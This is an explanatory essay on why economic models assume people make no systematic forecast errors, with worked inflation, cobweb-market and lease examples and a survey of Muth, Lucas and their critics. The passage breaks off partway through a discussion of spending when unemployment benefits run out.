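# Why economic models start by assuming no systematic prediction errors, with announced inflation as the example

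## What a systematic prediction error is

Rational expectations is the standard assumption in economics about how people forecast the future. Under this assumption, people can be wrong often and by a lot, but not in a direction they could have predicted. Economists use it as a null hypothesis, an assumption they keep until the evidence favours a specific alternative. The null is that people make no systematic errors, so an economist who thinks people will keep underestimating inflation has to give a reason.

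Economists call a forecast an expectation. Evans and Honkapohja (2001), in *Expectations, Economics of*, use the word for decision makers' views about future prices, sales, incomes, taxes and similar quantities. A worker who signs a one-year contract has some idea of what prices will do over that year, and so does a bank that lends at a fixed rate. People act on their forecasts, and those actions affect the economy, so an economic model needs some account of how people form them.

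### Inflation, wages and output

Inflation is the percentage rise in the general level of prices over a period, here a year. Write πₜ for inflation in year t, and πᵉₜ for the rate that people expected for that year when the year before ended. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

eₜ = πₜ − πᵉₜ

If people expected 3 per cent inflation and got 5, the error is plus two percentage points. A positive error means that prices rose faster than people expected.

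The nominal wage is the amount of money a worker is paid, and the real wage is what that money buys. If pay rises by 3 per cent while prices rise by 5 per cent, the nominal wage goes up but the real wage falls by about 2 per cent. Employers and workers usually settle pay in advance, so they have to forecast inflation to estimate the real wage they are agreeing to.

The output gap measures how far production is above or below its normal level, usually as a percentage. In *The Output Gap*, an International Monetary Fund explainer, Jahan and Mahmud call that normal level potential output, meaning what an economy produces at full capacity without straining. Output can exceed it for a time when factories and staff work beyond their most efficient pace. Nobody observes potential output directly, so every figure for the gap is an estimate.

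The Phillips curve connects inflation to the output gap. A. W. H. Phillips found in British data for 1861 to 1957 that wages rose quickly when unemployment was low and slowly when it was high, and many economists came to treat curves of this kind as a menu from which a government could choose. Kevin Hoover's Econlib encyclopedia entry on the curve explains why Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected. Suppose the government pushes up spending. Firms raise their prices faster than workers had anticipated, and with more revenue they hire more people, even at slightly higher money wages. Workers accept because they have not yet noticed that their higher pay buys less. Once they expect the higher inflation, they ask for raises to match, and the real wage and employment return to where they were. *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought* (Mankiw and Reis, 2018)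 quotes Friedman as saying that the temporary trade-off comes "not from inflation per se, but from unanticipated inflation".

The simplest version of the curve puts that in one line:

output gapₜ = a(πₜ − πᵉₜ), with a greater than zero

The bracket is the forecast error. If a is one half, inflation two points above what people expected goes with output 1 per cent above normal. Tesfatsion's *Introductory Notes on Rational Expectations* uses the price level instead of inflation, which is equivalent because people already know last year's prices. In either form, output departs from normal only when people have got the forecast wrong. Humphrey (1986) attributes this version to the New Classical economists, who assume that the labour market is always in balance. Other schools let output move for other reasons too, such as wages fixed by contract. In the New Classical version, though, a government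 can keep output above normal only by keeping people's forecasts too low.

### Errors that people could have predicted

Suppose inflation runs at 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent in four successive years, and everyone expects last year's rate to continue. Their forecasts for the second, third and fourth years are 2, 4 and 6 per cent, each two points too low. Workers whose raises match their forecasts end the fourth year with a real wage about 5.6 per cent lower than at the end of the first, and on the simple Phillips curve output stays above normal throughout. Yet anyone who had tracked the past errors could have corrected the forecast by adding two points.

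That is a systematic error, meaning one that the forecaster could have predicted from information they already had. Errors are systematic if their average is not zero, as in this example, in which case the forecasts are biased. They are also systematic if they correlate with something the forecaster knew when making the forecast. *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, a blog post by critics of the standard assumption, uses the same two criteria, so both sides agree at least on the definition.

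Prediction errors can average zero and still be systematic, as an old model from agricultural economics shows. In the cobweb model, growers must decide how much to plant a season before they learn the price. When they expect a high price they plant a lot, and the large harvest drives the price down. Suppose the price is always 200 minus the price growers expected, and they always expect last season's price again. If the last price was 110, they expect 110 and get 90. Next season they expect 90 and get 110. Their errors alternate between −20 and +20 forever. These errors average zero, but anyone could predict each one exactly from last season's price, which every grower knows.

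Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, observed that growers in a cobweb model ordinarily expect a high price just when the model predicts a low one, and vice versa. He cited the economist Henry Schultz, who had noted that such farmers do not learn from experience but did not consider this improbable enough to rule out.

A single condition covers both kinds of failure. Let Iₜ₋₁ stand for everything the forecaster knew at the end of year t−1, and read E(… | Iₜ₋₁) as "the average to be expected, given that information". Errors are unsystematic when

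E(eₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = 0

The best guess about a forecaster's next error is zero, whatever the forecaster knew. If that holds, the errors average zero over the long run and do not correlate with anything in Iₜ₋₁. Since Iₜ₋₁ includes past errors, one year's error does not help predict the next. Groth (2016) explains in *Uncertainty, expectations, and asset price bubbles* that if past errors did help, the forecaster could use them to improve the forecast.

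Evans and Honkapohja turn the condition into a regression, eₜ = φzₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where z is any variable the forecaster could see at the time and u is the unexplained part. If φ differs from zero, the forecaster did not use all the information in z. Economists run this kind of regression on survey forecasts.

### Large errors and predictable errors

Whether an error is systematic doesn't depend on its size. Suppose that over four years Anna's forecast errors are +6, −5, −4 and +3 points, with no pattern she could have spotted beforehand, while Ben's are +0.5 every year. Ben comes much closer to the truth each time, perhaps because he has better sources, but his error is systematic. He could remove it by adding half a point to each forecast, whereas Anna knows nothing that would let her improve hers.

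A large forecast error, then, is weak evidence of a bad forecasting method. An Econlib post replying to the economist David Glasner gives the example of roulette. An American wheel has 38 squares, two of them green. A spectator who expects the ball not to land on green will sometimes be wrong, but that expectation was still the right one given the odds. Similarly, an unforeseen oil embargo can push inflation six percentage points above every forecast, even if the forecasting methods were sound.

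A few errors in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster is making a systematic error. If each error is as likely to be positive as negative, and the years are independent, the errors in any three consecutive years will all be positive one time in eight. The errors are systematic only if the forecaster had reason beforehand to expect the next one to be positive. In the rising-inflation example, the forecaster has that reason because inflation climbs by exactly two points a year. Real inflation is less regular, so it takes many years of data to tell bias from bad luck.

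### Adaptive and rational expectations

Expecting last year's rate is the extreme case of a broader rule, adaptive expectations. Evans and Honkapohja trace the idea back to Irving Fisher and credit its formal introduction, in the 1950s, to Phillip Cagan, Milton Friedman and Marc Nerlove. People start from their previous forecast and correct it by a fraction λ of the last error:

πᵉₜ = πᵉₜ₋₁ + λ(πₜ₋₁ − πᵉₜ₋₁), with λ above 0 and at most 1

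With λ equal to 1, people ignore their old forecast and expect last year's rate. With a smaller λ they adjust more slowly, and in the rising-inflation example their errors are larger. The table starts from a correct forecast of 2 per cent in the first year.

| Year | Inflation | Forecast, λ = 1 | Error | Forecast, λ = ½ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 2 | +2 |
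| 3 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 3 | +3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 4.5 | +3.5 |

If inflation kept climbing by two points a year, the slower group's error would settle at four points. Groth shows, by repeatedly substituting the formula into itself, that an adaptive forecast is a weighted average of past inflation rates, with weights that add up to one and are smaller for earlier years. An average of past rates cannot exceed the highest of them, so if inflation reaches a new high every year, adaptive forecasters underestimate it every year, whatever their λ.

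A more sophisticated rule can work in that case. Under extrapolative expectations, people forecast inflation by adding some portion of the latest change to the latest rate. Someone who added the whole change would have correctly forecast 6 and then 8 for the last two years. But if inflation then levelled off at 8, the same person would forecast 10. Any fixed rule works for some patterns of inflation and makes predictable errors for others.

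Whether a forecasting rule produces systematic errors depends on how the thing it forecasts behaves, so the adaptive rule is not always a mistake. If each year's inflation equals last year's plus an unpredictable change (a random walk), last year's rate is the best forecast. Muth noted that an adaptive rule that adjusts more slowly is the best forecast when some shocks last and others pass, provided that people pick the right λ for the mixture.

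Rational expectations starts from that dependence. Instead of fixing a rule in advance, the modeller sets people's forecast equal to the one the model itself implies, given what they know:

πᵉₜ = E(πₜ | Iₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side, the conditional expectation, is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because the forecast equals this average, the expected error given the same information is zero, so there is no systematic error. Thomas Sargent, who helped develop the theory, explains in his Econlib entry on it that a systematic gap between forecast and outcome means a regular or predictable one.

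The model's own forecast has to account for its effect on the outcome. In the growers' example, the price equals 200 minus the price they expect, so a forecast of 110 leads to a price of 90, and a forecast of 90 leads to a price of 110. Only a forecast of 100 comes true when growers plant according to it. If weather also affects the price, the price will still differ from 100 in most seasons, but only by the effect of the weather, which nobody knew at planting time.

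### What rational expectations does not require

Avoiding systematic errors does not require perfect foresight. Suppose that, on all the evidence available in December, next year's inflation is equally likely to be 3 or 5 per cent. The rational forecast is 4 per cent. It will be wrong by one percentage point either way, but the error is unsystematic because nothing known in December shows whether the forecast is too high or too low. Groth treats perfect foresight as the limiting case in which the model contains no chance events, so the forecast equals the outcome.

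People need not agree with one another either. Muth said explicitly that his hypothesis did not make everyone's predictions the same. He applied it to the average forecast across firms, and showed that individual departures hardly affect the market as long as they are not strongly correlated. In a well-known model by Robert Lucas, people see prices in their own locality before national figures come out, so they form different forecasts of national demand, each sensible given what that person has seen. Many later models do give everyone the same beliefs, which Mankiw and Reis, following Sargent, call a "communism of beliefs". Theorists adopted this assumption partly because it was elegant, but it is stronger than Muth's. Evidence that people disagree does not by itself show that anyone is making systematic errors.

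Full information is harder to separate out, because economists use "rational expectations" in two senses. Tesfatsion distinguishes a weak form, in which people make the best use of whatever information they have, from a strong form, in which they also know everything the modeller knows, including the model's equations and everyone else's decision rules. She calls this extra assumption "totally incredible" as a description of real people, though useful as a benchmark. Groth uses the term in something close to the strong sense and says that people in such a model already know how the economy works. The claim that people make no systematic errors needs only the weak form, but even the weak form assumes that true probabilities exist and that people never ignore usable information.

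The difference matters when some people get news late. If a firm receives market reports a month after its rivals, its errors will correlate with news the rivals already had. An outsider with the current reports could predict those errors, but the firm could not, so by the definition above they are not systematic.

Finally, people can have rational expectations without solving equations. Muth's hypothesis is about the forecasts people end up with, and he wrote that the "scratch work of entrepreneurs" need not resemble the economist's equations. Suppose a central bank keeps inflation at 2 per cent, give or take a disturbance that no one can foresee. A shopkeeper who has never heard of the Phillips curve, and who simply assumes every year that prices will go up by about 2 per cent because they generally do, has rational expectations.

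## Why "no systematic errors" is a sensible starting assumption

A shopkeeper can avoid systematic errors just by expecting prices to do what they usually do. This shows that avoiding them is possible, but assuming that people in general do so needs more justification. Economists have given several arguments, which support different conclusions, partly because economists use "null hypothesis" in more than one sense.

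### Three meanings of "null hypothesis"

In statistics, a null hypothesis is a precise claim that data can contradict. Here the null hypothesis is E(eₜ | Iₜ₋₁) = 0. Many tests on surveys of expected inflation have rejected it, but such tests can reject a true hypothesis. Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran (2005), in *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?*, simulated an economy in which everyone has rational expectations, ran the standard regressions on its inflation rates and forecasts, and found an apparent bias.

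Studies had found that firms' reported forecasts understate the changes that later occur. Muth also explained why this need not be a systematic error: rational forecasts would understate changes too, because they leave out whatever nobody could foresee. Suppose the foreseeable part of a price change has a variance of 1 and the unforeseeable part a variance of 3. A regression of forecasts on outcomes then has a slope of 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. Firms appear to predict only a quarter of each change, even though none of them could improve its forecast.

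Economists can also use a null hypothesis as a modelling default, which they keep when the research question is about something else and give up when a specific alternative does better. Simon Wren-Lewis, on his blog Mainly Macro, called rational expectations his "default expectations model". He added that this had never meant ignoring non-random errors, which economists can study as departures from the default. Robert Lucas, who brought the assumption into macroeconomics, called it a "technical model-building principle" and referred readers to Muth for evidence that it was plausible.

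Finally, there is the descriptive claim that real people, at least on average, do not err in predictable ways. Muth called his hypothesis "purely descriptive" to make clear that he was not telling firms what they ought to do. Finestone (2022), in *Darwinian rational expectations*, argues instead that the hypothesis is formally about how models represent people and does not commit economists to any claim about real forecasters. But he also thinks something is wrong if the representation looks nothing like them.

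The assumption of no systematic errors can be a reasonable default even when it is false. If households underestimate inflation by a tenth of a percentage point every year, a large enough survey will detect the error, but an economist studying something else may sensibly keep using the assumption.

### Profits from other people's errors

Muth's main argument was that predictable errors give someone a chance to make money. He used the cobweb market again, with a crop that growers cannot store and a harvest that also depends on the weather. Measure everything as a distance from its normal level, and let the demand slope be 2 and the supply slope 1:

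amount bought = −2p

harvest = pᵉ + u

Here p is the price, pᵉ is the price that growers expected at planting time, and u is the effect of the weather. Since buyers take the whole harvest,

p = −½pᵉ − ½u

Now suppose growers always expect last season's price. In season 0 a drought cuts the harvest by 16 and pushes the price 8 above normal. The weather is normal from then on.

| Season | Expected price | Harvest | Actual price | Forecast error |
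|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 | +8 | +8 |
| 1 | +8 | +8 | −4 | −12 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +6 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −3 |

Nobody could have predicted the first error. Every later one is −1.5 times the previous season's price, which all the growers know.

In season 1, a grower who expects a price 8 above normal plants until the last unit costs 8 above normal to grow, then sells it at 4 below normal and loses 12. A neighbour who foresaw the low price would plant less than usual. Muth also suggested that such an insider could sell forecasts to the growers or, if the crop keeps, trade in stocks of it. These activities reduce the errors that make them profitable. If growers responsible for half of the supply forecast correctly while the rest expect last season's price, the season 1 price is only 1.6 below normal. If everyone forecasts correctly, growers expect the normal price every season,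 since zero is the only solution of pᵉ = −½pᵉ.

Muth compared this with what economists knew about farm markets. If growers based their forecasts on last season's price, high forecasts would go with low prices, but studies of firms' forecasts had found that forecasts and prices usually moved in the same direction. In one study, the average forecast of farm prices was considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, although individuals differed a lot. In 1935, Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler had noticed that the cycle in hog prices was too long for the cobweb theory to explain. Muth warned that persistent shocks could also lengthen a cycle, so this evidence is weaker. Together, the findings still support the descriptive claim for the average forecast of people who trade in a market for a living.

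The argument is harder to extend to households. If a family underestimates inflation by two points, no trader can profit from the mistake. The family's employer may even gain, because the family accepts a smaller raise, and so has no reason to correct the forecast. Good forecasting also takes effort. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (DeCanio, 1979) objects to Muth that competition drives out poor forecasters only if the benefits of forecasting well exceed the costs. Those benefits can shrink quickly. In the farm market, taking each season's price as given, the growers' forecast errors cost them 72 in total profit in season 1, then 18, then 4.5. Halving an error cuts its cost by three quarters, so a small bias may last because removing it isn't worth the effort.

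The economist Scott Sumner argued in an Econlib post that households can rely on the forecasts of others, much as a car buyer who knows nothing about engines relies on *Consumer Reports*. He says people who have never studied monetary theory still notice when asset prices jump after a central bank's announcement, so it is enough that financial markets understand the policy and the public pays some attention to the markets. Finestone argues that accurate forecasting methods can become more common even if no one learns, because producers who forecast badly are more likely to go bankrupt. That mechanism works for hog farmers but not for households, which don't go out of business when they misjudge inflation.

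The profit argument is therefore strongest where specialists trade with their own money at stake. David Glasner, a critic of the default, wrote in reply to comments on his post *Making Sense of Rational Expectations* (2016) that the assumption is "actually not a bad assumption" in markets dominated by knowledgeable specialists, but a "horrible" one for economies in distress.

### Learning from repeated errors

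People may also correct their forecasts because their mistakes cost them money. A grower who kept the records in the table would soon notice that a high price one season meant a low price the next. Similarly, Cochrane (2023) argues in *Bob Lucas and his papers* that a central bank can surprise people with extra money in a recession once or twice, but then they come to expect it. In his view, rational expectations requires only that people "eventually catch on". This supports the descriptive claim in the long run, for events that keep happening.

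Economists have built models in which people estimate a forecasting rule from accumulating data, much as a statistician would. According to Wren-Lewis on Mainly Macro, much of this work is about how far such learning converges on rational expectations.

The assumption is less reliable when the situation is new. The economist Lars Syll, whose objections Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2013) summarises, argues that rational expectations could apply only in a world with stable probabilities. In the real world, structural breaks occur and much of the future is unknowable, so sensible people can make mistakes that turn out to be systematic. In *Rational Expectations* (2017), the econometrician David Hendry makes the point with location shifts, his term for unexpected changes in the average level of a quantity. Say inflation has fluctuated around 2 per cent for decades and then, without any announcement,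 starts to fluctuate around 6. Someone who forecasts by averaging the last ten years will be about 4 points too low in the first year, 3.6 in the second and 3.2 in the third, and will take ten years to catch up. Someone who expects last year's rate will catch up after one year, but in calm times will mistake every temporary fluctuation for a lasting change. Hendry adds that very different underlying changes can produce similar shifts, so people need a lot of data to work out what has happened.

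Noah Smith's *A great critique of Rational Expectations* (Noahpinion, 2015) quotes Charles Manski's point that people never see the outcomes of choices they didn't make. Smith illustrates this with two machines for pachinko, a Japanese form of gambling. A player correctly believes that machine A wins 51 per cent of the time, but also believes that machine B wins 40 per cent of the time, when it really wins 55 per cent. Since the player always uses A, they never discover the mistake. A country that can follow only one policy at a time is in a similar position.

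The first miss after an unannounced shift is not a systematic error, because nothing people knew would have predicted it. The next few are debatable, since two years of 6 per cent inflation might be bad luck, and abandoning the old average slowly may be the best anyone can do. Hendry's argument does refute the stronger claim that forecasts will be right on average over any given stretch of years. An economist studying the years just after a large shift has a specific reason to expect errors in one direction, and should therefore set aside the default assumption.

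Smith's gambler is a different case, because all the forecasts the gambler gets to check are correct. People can make the wrong choice forever without making any systematic errors in the forecasts they can check.

### Averaging over many people

Aggregate models depend mainly on average forecasts, and averages can be much more accurate than individual forecasts. Sumner cites the statistician Francis Galton, who studied the entries in a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Many guesses were far off, but the median was within about 1 per cent of the true weight.

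Averaging shrinks individual mistakes but not shared ones, which is both the strength of this argument and its main weakness. Person i's error is c + dᵢ, where c is a mistake that everyone shares and dᵢ is that person's own. If the individual parts are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, their average over 10,000 people has a standard deviation of 4/√10,000, or 0.04 points. A shared mistake of 1 point is still 1 point after averaging.

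Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. In a passage quoted on the blog Angry Bear, the economist Tyler Cowen describes entrepreneurs who misread the same recent history, so that their errors magnify one another. He suggests this as a simple explanation for a widespread financial crisis. When a reader raised shared biases with Sumner, he replied that forecasts are unlike opinions about trade or immigration, because people eventually find out which forecasts were right. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on people learning from their errors, because averaging alone does not remove mistakes that everybody makes.

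In another Econlib post, Sumner asks how one should model people's guesses about the number of jellybeans in a jar. An economist who has counted the beans could assume that the average guess is 60 per cent of the true number, or 150 per cent, but would need a reason to pick either. Without evidence about the direction of a shared mistake, the natural assumption is that the average guess is correct. This supports the modelling default but is little evidence of how accurate people's guesses are.

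Glasner found a less obvious gap, which is that forecast errors can cancel while their effects on output may not. Suppose that in the farm market, growers with half of the supply expect a price 4 above normal, and the others expect 4 below. The optimists plant 2 more and the pessimists 2 less, so the harvest is normal. But if the optimists are short of land and can add only 0.5, the harvest is 1.5 below normal and the price is 0.75 above. If this split recurs every season, the average forecast is always the normal price, but the actual price is always higher. Muth avoided the problem by assuming that every relation in his market was linear.

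### The freedom to choose an error

If economists can assume any forecast errors they like, a model can fit any data. Take the simple Phillips curve with a = ½, so that the output gap is half the forecast error, and suppose inflation is 5 per cent in each of three years. Output is 1 per cent above normal in the first year, 2 per cent below in the second and normal in the third. An economist can fit all three years exactly by assuming that people expected inflation of 3, 9 and 5 per cent, but this does not help to predict output in the fourth year.

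Cochrane remarks that "there are a thousand arbitrary ways to be irrational". Robert Waldmann builds his argument on this point in *What is The Rational Expectations Assumption For*, a post on Angry Bear. He argues that expectations matter so much that economists who can choose them freely can predict whatever they want, such as a boom after spending cuts because business confidence will rise. A model meant for prediction therefore needs a rigid assumption, and he considers rational expectations the least bad one. He also says that this is no reason to think people actually have rational expectations.

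The argument also does not favour rational expectations over every other rule, since adaptive expectations with a fixed λ would be just as rigid. In the 2013 debate that Bruegel reviewed, Waldmann preferred adaptive expectations for modelling rich countries because, he argued, most Americans plainly ignore what economists and the media say about inflation. He also complained that economists can reconcile any data with rational expectations, presumably by changing some other part of the model. If so, the assumption constrains modellers less than it appears to.

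The assumption can also fail because, as Glasner notes, expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling. If firms raise prices at the rate they expect other firms to, and the central bank supplies enough money for them to do so, inflation will be 2 per cent when everyone expects 2 and 8 per cent when everyone expects 8. Neither forecast has a systematic error, so the economist cannot use the assumption to choose between them.

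A disciplined assumption can still be false. Waldmann would therefore use this one only for questions about what will probably happen, not about what might happen. His example is Olivier Blanchard's proposal that central banks aim for 4 per cent inflation instead of 2, so that they could push real interest rates lower in a deep crisis. Blanchard only had to assume that nobody could rule out a crisis, so a model in which crises never occur is no evidence against him.

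Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *The Utility and Disutility of Rational Expectations*, similarly distinguishes between using the assumption as a technical shortcut and letting it drive a strong conclusion, such as the claim that no systematic policy can steady output. He often uses the assumption himself, and thinks that no graduate programme teaches economists to tell the two uses apart very well.

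### Policies that depend on fooling people

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models of national economies, built from past data, to predict the effects of untried policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this could fail even if a model fitted the past perfectly. The equations describe past behaviour, which depended on what people expected, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas said that little in this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was new. It grew out of Friedman and Phelps's objection to the Phillips curve, as Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains.

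Lucas showed how the curve could arise among people who make no systematic errors at all. Each supplier sees the price of its own product, but not the general price level. A price that is 4 per cent higher than expected may reflect general inflation, in which case there is no reason to produce more, or stronger demand for that product, in which case there is. The supplier divides up the surprise according to how variable each has been. If σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value, and τ² is the variance of the product's price relative to others, the share that the supplier attributes to its own product is

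θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

With equal variances θ is one half, so the supplier treats 2 of the 4 points as extra demand. Let each such point raise its output by 1 per cent. Across the whole economy the product-specific differences cancel, which leaves

output gap = θ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose now that inflation has always varied unpredictably around an average of 2 per cent. People expect 2 every year, and the data fall along the line

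output gap = ½ × inflation − 1

An adviser who trusts this equation will conclude that 6 per cent inflation would keep output 2 per cent above normal. But once people know that inflation will average 6 per cent, they expect it, so the average output gap is zero and the equation becomes ½ × inflation − 3. If the new policy also makes the general price level more erratic, tripling σ², θ falls to one quarter and each point of surprise inflation raises output half as much as before. The adviser could have collected decades of data under the old policy without seeing any sign of this.

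Assumptions about what firms expect can greatly change the estimated effect of a policy. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit for buying equipment increased investment, treating firms as though they expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that is available for a year at a time, with gaps of about five years. Firms would hurry to buy while it lasted, and he estimated the effect at about 4.5 times what the usual method implied, though he thought more realistic delays would reduce that somewhat.

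The best argument for the default when judging policies is probably that, if people in a model make errors in a fixed pattern, the government in that model can exploit the pattern forever. Bruegel also reports David Levine's view that theories built on other kinds of expectations would become wrong once people believed them and acted on them. The economist Moll wants to replace rational expectations but still asks that any substitute have some immunity to the Lucas critique.

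The argument is less decisive about how people move from an old forecast to a new one. Lucas denied giving people "unnatural powers" to see at once what a policy really is, and he expected most adjustment to be slow. A policy that fools people for five years has real effects for five years, and a government facing an election may not care what happens after that. Barkley Rosser, commenting on Wren-Lewis's defence of the assumption, accepted that people revise their forecasts when policy changes, but said that those forecasts may not be rational before or after the change. He is right that the critique shows only that forecasts change. Cochrane also concedes that Lucas's own prediction that only unexpected money affects output did not hold up.

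Still, an economist comparing lasting policies has to assume something about what people will eventually forecast, and assuming they never notice their systematic errors is worse than assuming they already have. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence".

### The economist's own knowledge

Cochrane calls rational expectations "really just a humility condition". An economist who writes a model in which the public keeps making a mistake is claiming to know something that the public will never find out. If the model is right, Cochrane argues, people can read it, change their forecasts and so make it wrong. Sumner argues that an economist whose model implies 7 per cent inflation shouldn't assume, without evidence, that the public expects 3 or 13. He likes Bennett McCallum's term, "consistent expectations", because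 it doesn't imply that anybody is especially clever.

Critics find the same assumption arrogant, since the model may be wrong. Edmund Phelps complained that the people in these models knew the "correct" model, which was always the analyst's, "whatever that model might be that day". Manski argued that ordinary people face the same problems of inference as economists, who often cannot learn the true probabilities. He found it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally rational. If two economists' models predict 3 and 7 per cent inflation for the same year, and each economist assumes that the public agrees with his own model, at least one of them must be wrong about the public.

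The humility argument still holds, but in a narrower form. It is a rule about consistency within a model and doesn't show that the model or its forecast is correct. Still, doubt about the model doesn't justify assuming that the public will err in a particular direction. An economist who doesn't know whether inflation will be 3 or 7 per cent has no basis for saying that people will underestimate it. Humility is a reason for the weak form of rational expectations, in which people make the best use of what they know, but formal models, as Glasner notes, require more.

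### How firmly to hold the default

In 2013 Wren-Lewis defended rational expectations in a reply to Syll, largely by comparing it with the alternatives. He wanted an assumption simple enough to solve a model with. Syll had pointed him to behavioural economics and to Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg's "imperfect knowledge" approach, but he thought neither was practical enough for everyday use. In his view, that left a choice between rational expectations and something naive like adaptive expectations, which would have people ignore monetary policy, the state of the economy and everything in the news. He found that hard to believe, because mistakes about inflation cost workers and firms money and a whole industry sells economic forecasts. He compared rational expectations with economists' routine assumption that firms set prices to maximise profits. Firms may not know exactly how demand responds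 to price, but the assumption comes closer to their behaviour than a fixed mark-up on costs would.

Rosser replied that many surveys and experiments show rational expectations hold only for a minority of people, some of the time. Wren-Lewis told another critic that he had never claimed rational expectations were necessarily better, and that the question was empirical and the answer would depend on context. So he was not defending them very strongly as a description of people.

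Glasner objected to how economists use the default. He had written of the "tyrannical methodology of rational expectations", meaning the habit of excluding every other assumption because it violates some axiom of rationality. He thought rational expectations had an important place, but that economists should choose the assumption to suit the problem. Wren-Lewis did not see any tyranny. He thought naive forecasts might be the better baseline for some variables, perhaps including certain aspects of risk, but he did not extend that to inflation over the business cycle in a country with an independent central bank.

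## Telling a constraint on action from a failure to anticipate

Critics of the default assumption often point to people who suffered losses that anyone could have foreseen. Such behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because what people do depends on what they are able to do and how they choose, as well as on their forecasts. Someone who falls short of the best plan may have made a predictably wrong forecast. They may also have forecast correctly but been unable to act on it, or been able to act and chosen badly.

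### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a tenant signs a one-year lease at $1,000 a month. Three months later the city announces a large housing development that will open at the end of month six, and everyone correctly expects rents to fall to $900. The tenant can't leave the lease and keeps paying $1,000, which adds up to $600 more than the market rent over the last six months. Someone who saw only the payments might wrongly conclude that the tenant had failed to foresee the fall.

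A lack of credit can have a similar effect. Most models of saving assume that an extra dollar matters more to people when they are spending little, so people do best by spending about the same every month. Take a household with no savings that earns $2,000 a month and knows it will earn $3,000 from month seven. Ignoring interest, its best plan for the year is to spend $2,500 a month, borrowing $500 a month for six months and then repaying it. If no bank will lend to it, it has to spend $2,000 a month and then $3,000. Its spending jumps when the raise arrives, just as it would if the raise had been a surprise.

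People can also choose badly when their forecast is correct and nothing constrains their choice. In David Laibson's model of self-control, people are present-biased, meaning they give full weight to today and, say, half weight to everything later. Offered $10 today or $15 tomorrow, such a person takes the $10, because tomorrow's $15 counts as only $7.50. Offered $10 in 30 days or $15 in 31, the same person prefers to wait for the $15, because both amounts count for half. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $10.

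People can also choose badly because of money illusion, which means judging sums of money without adjusting for prices. A worker who knows that prices will rise by 5 per cent may accept a 3 per cent raise, yet refuse a 2 per cent pay cut when prices are stable, although the real wage falls by about 2 per cent either way. In the Econlib post that mentions Galton's ox, Scott Sumner says he uses rational expectations in all his work and also assumes money illusion. The two assumptions are compatible because money illusion affects how people choose, not how they forecast.

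### Why look for a constraint first

If the lease fully accounts for the tenant's overpayment, the payments are not evidence about the tenant's forecast. The lease is already in writing, whereas blaming a bad forecast means assuming an error in a particular direction, which needs a specific reason under the default assumption of no systematic errors.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If tenants overpaid because they were wrong about rents, they would try to move or renegotiate as the news spread, whenever their leases ended. If they overpaid because their leases bound them, each tenant would stop overpaying when their own lease ended.

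This rule is about what to check first. It doesn't imply that constraints are more likely than errors, and an economist who looks for a constraint and doesn't find one has to consider other explanations. Many researchers skip this check. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, reviewed research on consumers who lose money by not acting on available information. They separate frictions, such as the cost of searching or switching, from "mental gaps", such as a wrong view of how the world works. Most of the highly cited papers they reviewed either presumed a single mechanism or lumped several together.

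They add that the difference matters more for some policies than for others. A government that moves people into a better option by regulation or by changing the default mainly needs to know how much people are losing, while one that tries to remove a particular obstacle needs to know that this obstacle is what holds people back. A website listing current rents would not help the tenant in the example, but a law allowing tenants to leave at a month's notice would.

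### Two tests

One way to tell a constraint on action from a failure to anticipate is to give people the correct forecast and see whether they behave differently. Another is to remove the constraint and see whether their behavior changes.

| Explanation | Give the correct forecast | Remove the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Predictably wrong forecast | Behaviour changes | No change |
| Constraint on action | No change | Behaviour changes |
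| Bad choice | No change | No change |

Telling the tenant that rents will fall changes nothing, because the tenant already knows. If the landlord offers to cancel the lease without a penalty, the tenant moves out or asks for a lower rent. Likewise, reminding the household that cannot borrow about its raise does not change its spending, but if a bank offers it a loan, it spends more at once.

A tenant might have a lease and also be unaware that rents are about to fall. Neither giving the tenant a forecast nor cancelling the lease would then change the tenant's behavior by itself, and the tenant would look like someone who simply chooses badly. To rule out that explanation, an economist has to try both changes together.

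Someone with poor self-control will spend more as soon as they get credit, so they will seem to have lacked only credit. The amounts borrowed help tell the two cases apart. If lack of credit was the only problem, the household in the example should borrow $500 a month and stop after six months. Borrowing $1,500 in the first month indicates another problem.

An economist also has to ask what people knew when they could still choose. The tenant could not act on the forecast in month three, but could have acted on it before signing. If the city announced the development after the tenant signed, nobody could have predicted the loss at signing, so the tenant made no systematic error. If the city announced it a week before signing and the tenant ignored it, the lease still constrains the tenant in month six, but because of an earlier mistake.

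### When unemployment benefits run out

It is harder to classify people who had months of warning and could have prepared. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, studied such a case using anonymised bank records from about 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits by direct deposit between January 2014 and June 2016. In the 17 states used for their main results, benefits lasted six months, so people who were still out of work could easily work out in advance when their benefits would end.

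They tracked monthly spending on goods that people use up quickly, such as groceries and fuel, and compared it with spending by employed households. Spending fell by 6 per cent around the time people lost their jobs, then by less than 1 per cent a month while benefits lasted. When the benefits ran out, it fell by 12 per cent, more than in all the previous months combined. Grocery spending dropped by 16 per cent and drugstore spending by 15 per cent, while payments on debts and utility bills fell much less.

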